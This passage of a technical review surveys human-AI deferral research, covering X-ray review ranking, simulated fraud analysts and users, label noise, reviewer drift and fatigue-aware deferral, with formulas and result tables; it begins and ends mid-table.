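| Clearing healthy patients worth five times as much | 5/6 | −0.112 | 0 of 7 | 97.4% |

The radiologists' answers and the model's probabilities were identical in all three rows. Under the third scheme, the model rarely gave a probability near 5/6, and even a strong disagreement seldom moved the estimate across 5/6. In 18 of the 25 pairs, no X-ray had any boundary regret, so those pairs had no correlation to compute. The 97.4% is more informative than the −0.112, which comes from the other seven pairs and is weak evidence of a truly negative relationship.

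A larger check used six versions of the classifier and all eight radiologists, or 240 pairs. The correlations were +0.470, +0.196 and −0.056, so the small negative value under the second scheme did not recur. As before, expertise and decision value were most closely related under equal rewards.

The reference answers are another weakness. In *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined the same X-rays using the votes of all five reference radiologists. Three other radiologists matched the majority about 95% of the time when at least four of the five agreed, but only 63% when they split three to two. On split cases, a radiologist's measured value partly reflects agreement with colleagues, who may be wrong. The readers also had no patient histories or earlier images, and Irvin and colleagues note that this can reduce diagnostic performance.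 With that information, a radiologist might change more decisions.

### Choosing which X-rays to review

If a hospital can review only some X-rays, it could rank them by expected boundary regret before any radiologist looks at them. It would have to predict both what the radiologist is likely to say and how each answer would change the probability of disease. Shah and colleagues compared this ranking with simpler ones when 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of cases could be reviewed. One ranked cases by how close the model's probability was to the reward threshold, and another by the model's uncertainty. A third, called learned deferral here, used a classifier trained to predict whether a review would increase the reward. They tested both logistic regression and a small decision tree as the classifier.

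The table gives the extra reward per 100 X-rays, compared with no review. Under equal rewards, one point is one more correct decision.

| Reward scheme | Budget | Boundary regret | Distance to threshold | Uncertainty | Learned deferral (logistic) | Learned deferral (tree) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5% | 4.59 | 3.95 | 3.95 | 1.52 | 3.98 |
| Equal | 20% | 16.38 | 14.38 | 14.38 | 6.97 | 15.23 |
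| Equal | 50% | 33.25 | 27.97 | 27.97 | 24.85 | 32.53 |
| Disease × 5 | 5% | 5.14 | 4.90 | 4.29 | 4.77 | 4.86 |
| Disease × 5 | 20% | 19.14 | 18.89 | 14.86 | 18.79 | 18.57 |
| Disease × 5 | 50% | 41.13 | 41.61 | 29.55 | 41.34 | 39.62 |
| Healthy × 5 | 5% | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.22 |
| Healthy × 5 | 20% | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Healthy × 5 | 50% | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.23 | 0.35 |

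Under equal rewards, boundary regret beat distance to the threshold in 20 to 25 of the 25 pairs, depending on the budget. Distance and uncertainty give the same ranking here because the threshold is 0.50, where the model is least certain. Ranking by how much the radiologist would improve the prediction gained only 9.15 points at the 20% budget, compared with 7.61 from choosing at random. This is the clearest evidence that the reviews that most improve the prediction are not necessarily the most useful for the decision.

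The advantage over ranking by distance to the threshold nearly disappears under the second scheme, where most pairs tied at budgets up to 20%, and is negligible under the third. It also depends on the model. In the 240-pair check, the lead under equal rewards at a 5% budget shrank to 4.07 against 4.03, but under the second scheme at a 20% budget it grew to 15.57 against 12.52. A hospital that already ranks cases by distance to a well-chosen threshold may gain little from the extra modelling.

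Much of the lead over learned deferral came from the choice of classifier. Replacing logistic regression with the small tree closed 80–91% of the gap under equal rewards. Each version trained on only 280 cases, and Shah and colleagues accept that a flexible enough learner with the same objective could reach the same ranking. They did not test the softmax or one-vs-all losses, so the result provides little evidence about those methods.

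There is also some reason to doubt the size of the gains. Under equal rewards, reviewing a random half of the X-rays added about 20 correct decisions per 100, so the model alone must have been wrong on roughly 40% or more. A better model would leave fewer errors to correct. The calibration method used for the model also can't move a probability from one side of 0.50 to the other, but the regression that adds the radiologist's answer can. Some of the gain may therefore come from correcting the model's bias, which a hospital could do without a radiologist. A fairer test would have recalibrated the model in the same flexible way before measuring the value of review.

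### Mistaken probabilities and disputed rewards

A small error in the estimated probabilities can make a review look valuable when it isn't. In the fraud example, if the true probabilities after the analyst's two possible opinions are 0.39 and 0.21, rather than the estimated 0.45 and 0.15, neither crosses the 0.40 threshold and the review is worth nothing.

Shah and colleagues tested this in simulations by multiplying or dividing the estimated odds by about 2.7, which can move a probability of 0.30 to 0.54. Without this distortion, the method never gave a positive value to a case whose true boundary regret was zero. In a task where opinions often changed the action, distorting the model's probability produced these false positives in about half of such cases. In a task with a dominant safe action, the same distortion had no effect, but distorting the probability estimated after the human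 opinion produced false positives in 23–40% of cases. A desk would need to check the calibration of both estimates, especially near the threshold.

Even perfect probabilities don't determine how much weight each kind of error should get. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) notes that decision thresholds are often uncertain in healthcare and criminal justice. Shah and colleagues ranked the X-rays under equal rewards, then scored the results with detecting disease worth five times as much. At budgets up to 20%, this ranking selected none of the X-rays selected by the ranking based on the correct rewards. At 20%, it gained about 12.5 points per 100 X-rays instead of 19.1. At 50%, it gained about 21, compared with 41 for the correct ranking and 27 for choosing at random.

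If a hospital's doctors disagree about how much weight to give a missed disease, the hospital could compute the ranking under each proposed weight and see which patients would lose their human review. Shah and colleagues recommend making this comparison and checking whether particular groups of patients are disadvantaged, but they leave the choice of weights to whoever governs the system.

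## How simulated experts are built

A program that stands in for a reviewer needs a source of right answers and a source of mistakes. The right answers can come from extra information that the model lacks, or from the true answer itself, which the program then sometimes changes. The mistakes may depend on a single property of the case or on many. Researchers have used four main constructions:

| Construction | Source of right answers | What the errors depend on |
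|---|---|---|
| A second model (Madras and colleagues) | Training on past cases with an extra feature | The second model's weaknesses, plus any errors added by hand |
| Known and unknown categories (Mozannar and Sontag) | The true answer | The true category |
| Instance-dependent noise (Alves and colleagues) | The true answer | The features of the case, the model's score and the true category |
| A simulated user of advice (Kesgin) | The AI's recommendation, or a random draw if the user overrides it | The user's expertise and attitude to risk, and the riskiness of the case |

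### A second model as the expert

Madras and colleagues simulated their expert with a second neural network of the same kind as the main model, but gave it one extra feature. In the test on criminal defendants, this feature was whether the person went on to commit a violent crime. It reveals the answer for defendants who reoffended violently, since they must have reoffended, but adds little for the rest. The researchers wanted to imitate a decision-maker who has extra information about some cases, a fact not given to the model. The expert was wrong 24% of the time, compared with 29% for the model. In a test on patients' health records, where the extra feature was the patient's main condition, the figures were 16% and 21%.

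The experimenters then made a biased version of this expert by rewarding the network during training for having different error rates for different groups. They made an inconsistent version by flipping each of the expert's answers about younger defendants with a 30% chance. This changes an accuracy of *a* to 0.3 + 0.4*a*, so an expert who judged 76% of younger defendants correctly would now judge only about 60% correctly.

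Alves and colleagues decided against this method for their simulated fraud analysts. Two models that share an algorithm and most of their features are likely to make many of the same mistakes, so the simulated expert may agree with the model more than a person would and correct fewer of its errors.

### Experts who know some categories

Mozannar and Sontag built a much simpler expert for the ten categories of CIFAR-10 photographs. It is always right about the first *k* categories and picks one of the ten at random for any other photograph. When *k* is 5, it is right 55% of the time, because it labels half the photographs correctly and has a one-in-ten chance of guessing each of the others. Researchers can compare a deferral policy with one trained only to recognise the expert's categories.

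In a version with 100 categories, the simulated expert is right 94% of the time in its categories of expertise. Mozannar and Sontag based that figure on the accuracy of the best image classifiers of the time, not on human accuracy.

This construction makes every photograph in a category equally hard, so a blurred cat is no harder than a clear one. It also exaggerates the differences between categories. Mozannar and Sontag built another expert by drawing answers from about 50 crowd workers' labels for each photograph. This expert was right 95.2% of the time overall, 91.0% on cats and 97.8% on horses. Its accuracy on cats and horses differs by about 7 percentage points, while the synthetic expert's accuracy differs by 90 points between known and unknown categories. The crowd-based expert is closer to human data, but it represents an average annotator with no individual strengths.

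The accuracy of other simulated experts in the same paper depends on one feature of the case instead of its category. A simulated radiologist is more accurate when an X-ray shows a medical support device, because the doctor may know such a patient's history. A simulated moderator's accuracy depends on whether a tweet appears to be in African-American English, which lets the experimenters study bias.

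Alves and colleagues object that experts like these have at most one simple pattern for a deferral method to learn. A method could pass the test even if it could not learn the more varied expertise of a real team.

### Errors that vary with the features of the case

*Instance-dependent noise* means errors whose probability varies with the features of the case. Alves and colleagues chose it for FiFAR because people are more likely to err on difficult cases, and difficulty should depend on the features. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, a later study by mostly the same researchers, uses the same method to test a deferral system called DeCCaF.

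The program starts with the true answer for an application and flips it with a probability that depends on the analyst and the case. For an application with features *x*, the two error probabilities are

P(refuse | honest) = σ(β₀ − α × s(x))

P(accept | fraudulent) = σ(β₁ + α × s(x))

where s(x) = (w · x + w_M × M(x)) / √(w · w + w_M²)

The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. The score s(x) measures how honest the application looks to this analyst. A higher score makes the analyst less likely to refuse an honest applicant and more likely to accept a fraudulent one.

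**Base error rates.** β₀ and β₁ set the analyst's error probabilities when s(x) is zero. At that value, an analyst with β₀ = −1 and β₁ = −1.5 refuses 27% of honest applicants and accepts 18% of frauds. Lowering both parameters makes the analyst more accurate. Lowering β₀ and raising β₁ makes the analyst more lenient, and the reverse makes the analyst more suspicious.

**Feature weights.** The list *w* has one weight per feature. A positive weight means that a higher value makes the application look more honest to the analyst. DeCCaF gives most features a 70% chance of a weight of zero and otherwise draws the weight from a normal distribution centred on zero, so analysts attend to different features and different numbers of them. The weight for the applicant's age instead averages −1, which makes every analyst more suspicious of older applicants, although the study doesn't examine fairness.

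DeCCaF also puts the features on similar scales so that those with large values don't dominate. It replaces each number with its percentile rank and subtracts 0.5. For age, this puts the oldest applicants near 0.5 and the youngest near −0.5.

Research has found that seeing the model's score affects people's decisions, so the formula includes M(x), a rescaled version of it. In FiFAR, M(x) is −0.5 for a score of 0, zero at the classifier's cut-off of 0.051, and 0.5 for a score of 1. An analyst whose weight w_M is zero would ignore the score. In DeCCaF, w_M averages −2, so a high score makes the analyst more likely to refuse.

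The square root in s(x) cancels the overall size of the weights, so only their relative importance matters. The parameter α sets how strongly the features affect the errors. They have no effect when α is zero, but when it is very high, the error probabilities approach 0 or 1, and the features and the true answer together determine almost every decision. DeCCaF draws α from a narrow range around 4 to give a wide spread of error probabilities.

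### One analyst and two applications

Suppose an analyst has the base rates above, an α of 4, and only two weights: −1 for age and −2 for the model's score. Application A comes from someone at the 10th percentile of age and has a model score of about 0.02. Its rescaled values are −0.4 for age and −0.3 for the score, so

s(A) = (0.4 + 0.6) / √5 = 0.447

If the applicant is honest, the chance of a wrongful refusal is σ(−1 − 4 × 0.447), or about 6%. Application B comes from someone at the 90th percentile of age and has a model score of about 0.62. All the signs reverse, so s(B) is −0.447.

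| | Chance of refusal if honest | Chance of acceptance if fraudulent |
|---|---|---|
| Application A: young applicant, low score | 6% | 57% |
| Application B: old applicant, high score | 69% | 4% |

For this analyst, A is an easy case if honest and a hard one if fraudulent, and the reverse is true for B. The analyst's decisions are also partly random. If B is honest and the program drew the decision twice, the two results would differ 43% of the time. Alves and colleagues included this randomness to imitate the inconsistency of real experts.

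Under this formula, the odds of refusal are about 12 times as high for a fraudulent A as for an honest A, and the ratio is the same for B. The features cancel out of this ratio, which is always e^(−β₀ − β₁), so by this measure they can make an analyst more or less suspicious but never better at telling fraud from honesty. A real analyst who had spent years on stolen identities might spot them much better than other frauds, but the formula can't represent this.

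### FiFAR's 50 analysts

Alves and colleagues divided their 50 analysts into four groups with similar rates of false alarms and detected frauds. They made some analysts perform worse than the model because studies have found that models outperform some human experts.

- *Standard* analysts depend on the model's score and, on average, 12 other features. They are on average as unfair to older applicants as the model is.
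- *Unfair* analysts are more likely to refuse honest older applicants.
- *Model-agreeing* analysts follow the model's score closely.
- *Sparse* analysts depend on fewer features.

The last three groups are variations on the standard one, and each allows a different test. With unfair analysts, for example, a researcher can check whether a deferral policy learns to send older applicants to someone else. Model-agreeing analysts reflect evidence that people differ in how much a model's advice sways them. They add less to the model because they tend to suspect the same applications it does.

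Feedzai later released the generator as a framework called OpenL2D, which other researchers can use to adjust the analysts' decision processes and workloads. The OpenL2D version of FiFAR contains all 50 analysts' decisions on 30,000 applications.

### DeCCaF's teams of nine

DeCCaF uses smaller teams and sets their quality by the cost of their errors. Its analysts review only applications that a model has flagged. The study has six scenarios, which combine two settings for how many applications the model flags with three for the cost of a wrongful refusal relative to a missed fraud. Each scenario has its own team of nine analysts. The base error rates change across the six teams, but the feature weights stay the same so that differences in results come mainly from the scenario.

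For each analyst, the program draws a target cost from a normal distribution. The mean is the average cost of the classifier that shares the work with the team, and the standard deviation is 20% of that cost. The program caps the target at 70% of the cost of refusing every flagged application.

The program then picks a random rate of missed frauds and works out the rate of wrongful refusals that gives the target cost. If π is the share of flagged applications that are fraudulent and λ is the cost of a wrongful refusal when a missed fraud costs 1, the target is

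cost = λ × (1 − π) × rate of wrongful refusals + π × rate of missed frauds

Two analysts can have the same cost but very different error rates. With λ at 0.057 and 16% of flagged applications fraudulent, an analyst who misses 10% of frauds and refuses 37% of honest applicants has about the same cost as one who misses 18% and refuses 10%. Finally, the program adjusts β₀ and β₁ until the analyst's average error rates on a month of applications match the chosen ones.

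The study gives two reasons for these limits. An analyst whose decisions cost more than refusing everything would make the team worse if cases were assigned at random. If the analysts were much worse than the classifier, a bank would have no reason to employ them, because the classifier is far cheaper.

The 70% limit is meant to trim draws around an average, but it can affect the simulated analysts' costs more than that average does. In one of the central scenarios, refusing every flagged application cost 4.79 per 100 on the test data, and the classifier cost 4.58. The limit would then be 70% of 4.79, or 3.35, and about nine in ten draws would be above it. The exact figures will differ because the program sets its targets on earlier data, but nearly all the analysts in such a scenario must be better than the classifier. A team's average cost is close to the classifier's only where the classifier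 does much better than refusing every flagged application.

### What the fraud analysts cannot do

DeCCaF's designers state that they assume a team of people and a model can do better than either alone. They checked that every pair of decision-makers had a good number of cases on which one was right and the other wrong, and concluded that the teams were suitable for testing deferral. This requirement is sensible for comparing deferral policies, because if one decision-maker were always best, there would be no benefit in choosing between them. But a test on these teams can't show whether a real bank's analysts add anything to its model.

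Flipping the true answer also gives even a mediocre analyst information about the outcome that isn't in the application, because the program uses the outcome to produce the decision. Madras and colleagues had to supply such information through a specific feature, so it was at least clear what information their expert had.

Each simulated analyst's error is a separate random draw, so once the case and its true answer are fixed, one analyst's mistake doesn't change the chance that another makes one. Two analysts like the one above would both refuse an honest applicant B 48% of the time (0.69 × 0.69). If two real analysts were misled by the same forged document, they could both be wrong as often as either one alone. Simulated analysts with similar weights tend to err on the same kinds of application, but they can't share a misunderstanding about something outside the recorded features. Using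 them to test second opinions would probably make second opinions look too useful.

Each feature has a *monotone* effect, meaning that increasing the feature always shifts the errors in the same direction. A simulated analyst therefore can't distrust both very young and very old applicants while trusting those in between. The effects of the features are also added separately in s(x), so the analyst can't treat a foreign phone number as suspicious only when the email address is new.

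Alves and colleagues warn that monotone effects may amplify bias. If an analyst distrusts a feature that is common among older applicants, every increase in the weight on that feature also raises the rate of wrongful refusals for older applicants. They advise researchers to check each analyst's error rates by age group instead of relying only on the weight for age.

The formula doesn't depend on time or earlier cases, so the simulated analysts never tire, learn or become careless after a run of honest applications.

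### Simulated users of advice

Kesgin's benchmark HCCD-DS v2 simulates advice rather than deferral. It contains 15,000 decisions by 50 simulated users. When a user accepts the AI's recommendation, the outcome is good if the AI was right. When the user overrides it, a random draw decides the outcome.

Each user has a fixed level of expertise *E* between 0 and 1, a fixed tolerance for risk *K*, and a level of trust *T* that changes with experience. After a success, trust rises by 5% of its distance from 1, and after a failure it falls by 15% of its current value. One failure lowers trust from 0.50 to 0.425, and it then takes three successes to bring it back above 0.50. Kesgin chose these rates to reflect *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to lose confidence in an algorithm quickly after seeing it make a mistake.

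If *C* is the AI's stated confidence, *R* the riskiness of the situation and *X* the quality of the AI's explanation, the chance of an override is

P(override) = (1 − T*) × (1 − C) × (1 + E × R × (1 − K)) + 0.02

where T* = X × C + (1 − X) × T

A good explanation makes the user rely more on the AI's stated confidence and less on past experience with it. The added 0.02 covers accidents and routine overrides. Users with expertise below 0.35 override only 4% of the time, which represents passive compliance. The chance that an override succeeds is

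P(success) = 0.52 + 0.38 × E − 0.12 × R × (1 − K)

with a minimum of 0.40 and a maximum of 0.95.

One example is a medical case with a risk of 0.67, an AI confidence of 0.60, and 0.50 for trust, risk tolerance and explanation quality. A user with expertise of 0.80 overrides the AI 25% of the time and succeeds in 78% of those overrides. A user with expertise of 0.20 overrides it 4% of the time and succeeds in 56%. If the AI is right 60% of the time at this confidence, the skilled user's overrides help and the novice's do slight harm.

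Neither formula depends on whether the AI is wrong. A skilled simulated user is more likely to override when the AI is unsure or the situation is risky, but not because they have noticed a mistake in the recommendation. Real doctors presumably override partly because they have seen something in the patient that the AI missed. Kesgin reports that expert overrides succeeded 81% of the time and novice overrides 50%, but most of this gap comes from the 0.38 × E term in the formula, so it isn't evidence about real people.

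Kesgin does address a related danger, *circular validation*, in which a model appears to predict human behaviour but has only learned the simulator's rules. In the first version of the benchmark, models predicted the users' decisions with an F1 score of 0.95. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of relevant cases a model finds with the share of its flagged cases that are correct.) Version 2 added continuous expertise, differences in risk tolerance and changing trust. When acceptances and overrides were weighted equally, the models scored between 0.47 and 0.55, while always predicting acceptance scored 0.47.

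The rules are now harder to recover, but that doesn't make them more human, because overrides are rare and partly random and would be hard to predict even if the rules were unrealistic. Kesgin acknowledges that the users' expertise never changes and that the simulation leaves out fatigue, learning and pressure from an employer. Kesgin recommends the benchmark for controlled tests before a system reaches real practitioners.

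## Noise in human answers, in labels and over time

Researchers use "noise" for at least four different problems. Each affects the comparative rule, under which a desk defers a case when the reviewer is more likely than the model to be right.

| Problem | Example at a fraud desk | Effect on the comparative rule |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | An analyst refuses an application on Monday but would have accepted it on Tuesday | The analyst is less likely to be right, so fewer cases should go to them |
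| Systematic bias | An analyst refuses too many older applicants | The analyst is less likely to be right on some cases, which the desk should send elsewhere |
| Label error | The bank records an undetected fraud as an honest customer | The desk misjudges how accurate the analyst and the model are |
| Drift | An analyst makes more mistakes late in a shift | The better decision-maker for the same case changes with time |

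Bias can do less damage than random error if the rejector's inputs include whatever the bias depends on. Suppose half of all applications are for personal accounts and half for business accounts. An analyst is right on 80% of applications overall, and the model is right on 75% of each kind. If the analyst's errors are random, it is best to defer every application, which gives 80% accuracy. If the analyst is always right about personal accounts but only 60% right about business accounts, deferring only the personal ones gives 87.5% accuracy.

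Random error also makes an analyst's strengths harder to learn. The method in *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) infers them from as few as 50 answers per expert, but it assumes that an expert treats similar cases alike. A majority vote reduces random error but doesn't remove a bias that most of the analysts share. If three analysts are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority vote is right 89.6% of the time.

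### How label errors hide the value of a review

A desk estimates accuracy by comparing past answers with the recorded truth. If there are two categories, an answer matches the record when both are right or both are wrong. Suppose a share *e* of the records are wrong, equally often for both categories and independently of anyone's mistakes. Someone whose true accuracy is *a* then appears to have an accuracy of

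a × (1 − e) + (1 − a) × e = e + (1 − 2e) × a

With 10% of the records wrong, a reviewer who is right 95% of the time appears to be right 86% of the time (0.855 + 0.005), and a model that is right 85% of the time appears to be right 78% of the time (0.765 + 0.015). The gain from deferring therefore appears to be 0.08, when it is really 0.10. If a review costs 0.09 times as much as an error, the desk will refuse a review that was worth its cost.

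The desk can reverse the calculation if it knows how often the records are wrong. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives a general formula for people who check a model's answers. If the checkers accept a share *s* of the right answers and a share *α* of the wrong ones, a model with true accuracy *θ* has an observed accuracy of r = sθ + α(1 − θ). Therefore

θ = (r − α) / (s − α)

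With *s* at 0.9 and *α* at 0.1, this turns 0.86 back into 0.95 and 0.78 back into 0.85. The result depends on accurate estimates of the error rates. A desk that believed only 5% of its records were wrong would calculate a gain of 0.089 and still refuse the review.

Medical researchers have the same problem when they judge a new test against an imperfect one. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* compares three corrections that use the older test's known error rates, which may come from an earlier validation study. All three assume that the two tests' errors are independent among patients with the same true condition.

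Symmetric, independent label errors shrink the measured accuracy gap between the reviewer and the model but don't reverse their order, as long as fewer than half the records are wrong. Errors that fall mostly in one direction can reverse it. Suppose 20 of 100 applications are fraudulent. The analyst catches 18 frauds and wrongly refuses 8 honest applicants, so 90 decisions are right. The model catches 10 frauds and wrongly refuses 2 honest applicants, so 88 are right. If the bank never discovers 30% of the frauds and records them as honest customers, the analyst will appear to be right on only about 85 applications, because catching an unconfirmed fraud counts as a mistake, while the model will still appear to be right on 88.

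### When the reviewer's own answers become the truth

The ranking can also fail when the recorded truth comes from the reviewer being judged. A bank that refuses an applicant never sees how that person would have used the account, and it may record the refusal as a fraud. Suppose an analyst is right 80% of the time and the model 90%, with independent errors. If every record copies the analyst's decision, the analyst appears to be right 100% of the time and the model 74%, so the desk will defer every case to the analyst, who is actually less accurate.

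This can happen when only 30% of the records are copied from the analyst. If the rest are correct, the analyst appears to be right 86.0% of the time and the model 85.2%. Correcting for an average error rate won't fix this, because the errors in the records are the analyst's own.

A test looks too accurate when it forms part of the standard used to judge it, which *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* calls *incorporation bias*. In the simulations of *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, an imperfect standard often caused only limited bias in the measured difference between two tests. The bias was strong only when one test's errors were closely correlated with the standard's errors and the other's were not. This is the situation when a reviewer who supplies the labels is compared with a model that doesn't.

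In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), the measured benefit of AI help depended on which labels the researchers used to score the answers. The same people annotated 50 medical images with and without help. Against the dataset's original labels, help appeared to improve accuracy strongly. The researchers then scored the answers against an independent radiologist standard, which left 27 unambiguous images. On these, accuracy was 78.4% without help and 80.8% with it. The gain may be smaller partly because this comparison excluded the ambiguous images, where help could matter more.

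An independent reference standard can still be inaccurate. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a review of AI for finding infections at the roots of teeth, gives the example of a three-dimensional scan read by someone who hasn't seen the ordinary X-ray. The reading is independent of the X-ray, but such scans detect only about 90% of the disease found in tissue samples.

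Training on reviewers' own answers can also make a shared bias permanent. In *Designing Closed Human-in-the-loop Deferral Pipelines*, Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi (2022) studied systems in which the people who receive deferred cases also supply the training labels. In their example, every expert is always right about one group of people and right half the time about the other. If 75% of the experts are biased against group A and 25% against group B, a randomly chosen expert is right 62.5% of the time on group A and 87.5% on group B. Training then rewards experts who agree with the system's combined answer, and on group A that answer comes mostly from biased experts. The researchers proved that this training doesn't reduce the accuracy gap between the groups.

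The proposed remedy is to start with some outside knowledge of who is good at what, such as which moderators write in the dialect of a post. In a test with two simulated experts who had opposite strengths, the system was right about 60% of the time when it started by trusting both equally. It was right 92% of the time in one run where the better expert for each type of case started with a weight of 0.6 and the other with 0.4. A desk could get similar information by having outsiders check a small sample of each analyst's decisions.

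### Accuracy that changes during the day

Even with perfect labels, an average can hide changes in a reviewer's accuracy. Suppose an analyst is right 95% of the time in the morning and 75% in the afternoon, while the model is always right 80% of the time. The analyst averages 85%, so a team that ignores the time of day will defer every case to the analyst and make 15 errors per 100 cases. Deferring only in the morning would reduce that to 12.5. Drift affects the decision only when the reviewer's accuracy crosses the model's. If the model were right only 70% of the time, the analyst would be the better choice all day, and tracking the analyst's accuracy would gain nothing.

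Ziyao Mou, Andrea Wynn and Eric Nalisnick, in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, replace the reviewer's fixed probability of being right with one that depends on the time step. As evidence of drift, they cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, who correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy patients in the early morning but 71.7% in the late morning. They also found drift among 2,571 crowd workers who had each labelled 200 photographs, though only 18 workers (less than 1%) became less accurate by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second halves. Nine of those 18 had passed the attention checks.

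Mou and colleagues built two versions of a time-aware rejector. One has a separate deferral score for each time step. The other is a recurrent network, which carries information forward from one case to the next. Its inputs are the current case and whether the reviewer's last checked answer was right. In training, whether the reviewer was right is known for every case, but in use it is known only for deferred cases, and the network otherwise keeps the last known result.

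They compared both versions with an ordinary deferral system that ignores time, using simulated reviewers on three tasks:

- **Photographs.** The reviewers' accuracy followed the records of three crowd workers over 50 steps. One worker was nearly perfect before a late collapse, one had a temporary lapse, and one changed more gradually.
- **Chest X-rays.** The reviewers tired during each day of a working week and partly recovered at midday. The pattern came from a study of trainee radiologists' reports.
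- **Tweets.** The reviewers followed invented curves over ten tweets as they judged whether each one was hateful, offensive or neither.

The table gives accuracy as a percentage for photographs and tweets. For X-rays, it gives the AUROC averaged over 14 conditions. The AUROC is the chance that the system scores an image with a condition higher than an image without it.

| Task and pattern of drift | Ignores time | Score for each time step | Reads recent record |
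|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, late collapse | 90.4 | 93.8 | 93.7 |
| Photographs, temporary lapse | 91.5 | 93.5 | 93.7 |
| Photographs, gradual change | 93.9 | 94.9 | 94.8 |
| X-rays, general department | 0.792 | 0.837 | 0.836 |
| X-rays, emergency department | 0.774 | 0.807 | 0.806 |
| Tweets, steady decline | 90.7 | 91.6 | 92.1 |
| Tweets, warm-up then fatigue | 91.1 | 92.4 | 92.5 |
| Tweets, improvement with practice | 93.0 | 93.4 | 93.9 |

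Both versions beat the ordinary system in every test, but the experimenters chose reviewers whose accuracy drifted a lot. For the X-rays, they first scaled the weekly pattern to the range of accuracies measured in radiologists, about 70% to 89%. That drift was too small to change the deferral decisions, so they amplified it until accuracy ranged from about 50% to 100%. They call this a stress test. It shows that the method can follow a strongly drifting reviewer, but it gives little reason to expect the same gain in a hospital.

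The reviewer's recent record also contributed less than the design suggests. On the photographs with a late collapse, the recurrent version gained 3.3 percentage points over the ordinary system and still gained 3.0 without any feedback, because it had mostly learned when the collapse would come. The table shows how many percentage points feedback added to its accuracy when that feedback was late, wrong or missing.

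| Feedback in the late-collapse test | Added accuracy |
|---|---|
| Immediate and correct, on deferred cases only | 0.36 |
| Delivered only every 10 steps | 0.15 |
| 30% of results wrong | 0.27 |
| Results for only a quarter of deferred cases | 0.25 |

Even the gain of 0.36 is uncertain, because its standard error is 0.21. For the other two workers, feedback never added more than 0.05 points. Delay did the most harm because an old result describes the reviewer's earlier state, while occasional wrong results tend to average out. A bank may need weeks to confirm a fraud, far longer than a delay of ten cases.

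Feedback helped more when a reviewer departed from the usual pattern. Mou and colleagues lowered each reviewer's accuracy by 15 percentage points for five steps without retraining the system. Feedback then added 0.58, 0.39 and 0.20 points for the three reviewers. But the recurrent version's lead over the ordinary system shrank during these dips, from 3.3 to 2.4 points, from 2.2 to 0.7 and from 0.9 to 0.2.

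In another test, the sequences ran ten steps longer than in training. When the gradually changing worker was 10 points less accurate than expected in those steps, the recurrent version did 1.6 points worse than the system that ignored time. The version with a score for each time step reused its last score and stayed slightly ahead. This simpler version might therefore better suit a desk whose shifts vary in length.

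A system that gets feedback only from deferred cases may also keep withholding cases from a tired analyst after the analyst has recovered, because it gets no new results once it stops deferring. Mou and colleagues suggest deferring an occasional case to check.

### Fatigue caused by the deferrals themselves

In those tests, a reviewer's accuracy changes with the time step, whatever the system does. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, tie it to workload instead, so each deferred case affects how well the reviewer handles later ones. If *n* is the number of cases the reviewer has handled in the session, accuracy during an initial warm-up is

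w(n) = w_start + (w_peak − w_start) × (n / n_peak)²

and after the peak it is

w(n) = w_base + (w_peak − w_base) / (1 + e^(k × (n − n_half)))

Here n_peak is the number of cases at which accuracy peaks, n_half is the number at which the decline is half complete, and *k* sets how steep the decline is. In one example session of 100 cases, accuracy starts at 90%, peaks at 100% after five cases and falls towards 70%. The decline is half complete after about 38 cases, and *k* is 0.1.

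A deferral that looks worthwhile by itself can be a mistake. Suppose this reviewer has handled 38 cases and will receive ten more. Deferring one more case now moves each of those ten one place further along the curve, for a total loss of w(38) − w(48), or about 0.07 correct answers. If the reviewer is only 5 percentage points more likely than the model to be right on the extra case, the model should keep it.

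The comparative rule treats each case separately, so it doesn't account for this later loss. Zhang and colleagues use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximise its total reward, here the number of correct answers in a whole session. Their system, FALCON, takes the current case and the reviewer's workload so far as input. A penalty during training keeps the deferral rate within a chosen range.

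They tested it on four image collections against four methods that assume constant human accuracy. FALCON had the highest accuracy, averaged over all deferral rates, on each collection, and its lead over the best alternative was between 0.9 and 3.0 percentage points. On photographs in 100 categories, the lead depended on how quickly the simulated reviewer tired:

| Simulated reviewer | FALCON | Best method that assumes constant accuracy |
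|---|---|---|
| Stays accurate | 79.6 | 78.8 |
| Normal fatigue | 76.9 | 73.1 |
| Rapid fatigue | 72.4 | 67.4 |

With the reviewer who stayed accurate, sharing the cases was no better than giving them all to one decision-maker. At a given workload, this simulated reviewer is equally accurate on every image, so no cases suit the reviewer especially well.

Zhang and colleagues also took a fatigue curve from a study of mammogram readers, whose detection rate fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. FALCON again did best, but the test used simulated answers on a different task, with pictures of colon tissue instead of mammograms. In the simulation, experts don't recover during short breaks, and easy cases tire them as much as hard ones.

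A workload model suits analysts who work mostly on deferred cases. For a radiologist who also does other work, the time of day may be a better guide than the number of deferred cases. A system could use both, but neither study tested that.

### Correcting an expert's answer instead of adopting it

Subtracting a known bias, as in the earlier weather example, can make a consultation worthwhile. Suppose the forecaster is always 2 degrees too high, plus random errors with an average square of 1. The average squared error is then 4 + 1 = 5. If the model's is 3 and a consultation adds a penalty of 0.5, adopting the forecast gives a total of 5.5, which is worse than using the model alone. Subtracting the 2 degrees removes the bias but leaves the random error, so the total falls to 1 + 0.5 = 1.5.

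Montreuil and colleagues let the correction depend on how far the expert disagrees with the model. If *h* is the model's prediction and *m* the expert's, the final prediction is

m + Δ(m − h)

where Δ is a cubic curve learned from earlier answers. The system chooses the expert and the curve before it sees the answer. It combines a curve fitted to that expert's own history with one fitted to all the experts, which helps when an expert is new.

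They compared this method with seven that adopt answers unchanged. The costs below are average squared errors plus consultation fees.

| Data | With correction | Best method without correction |
|---|---|---|
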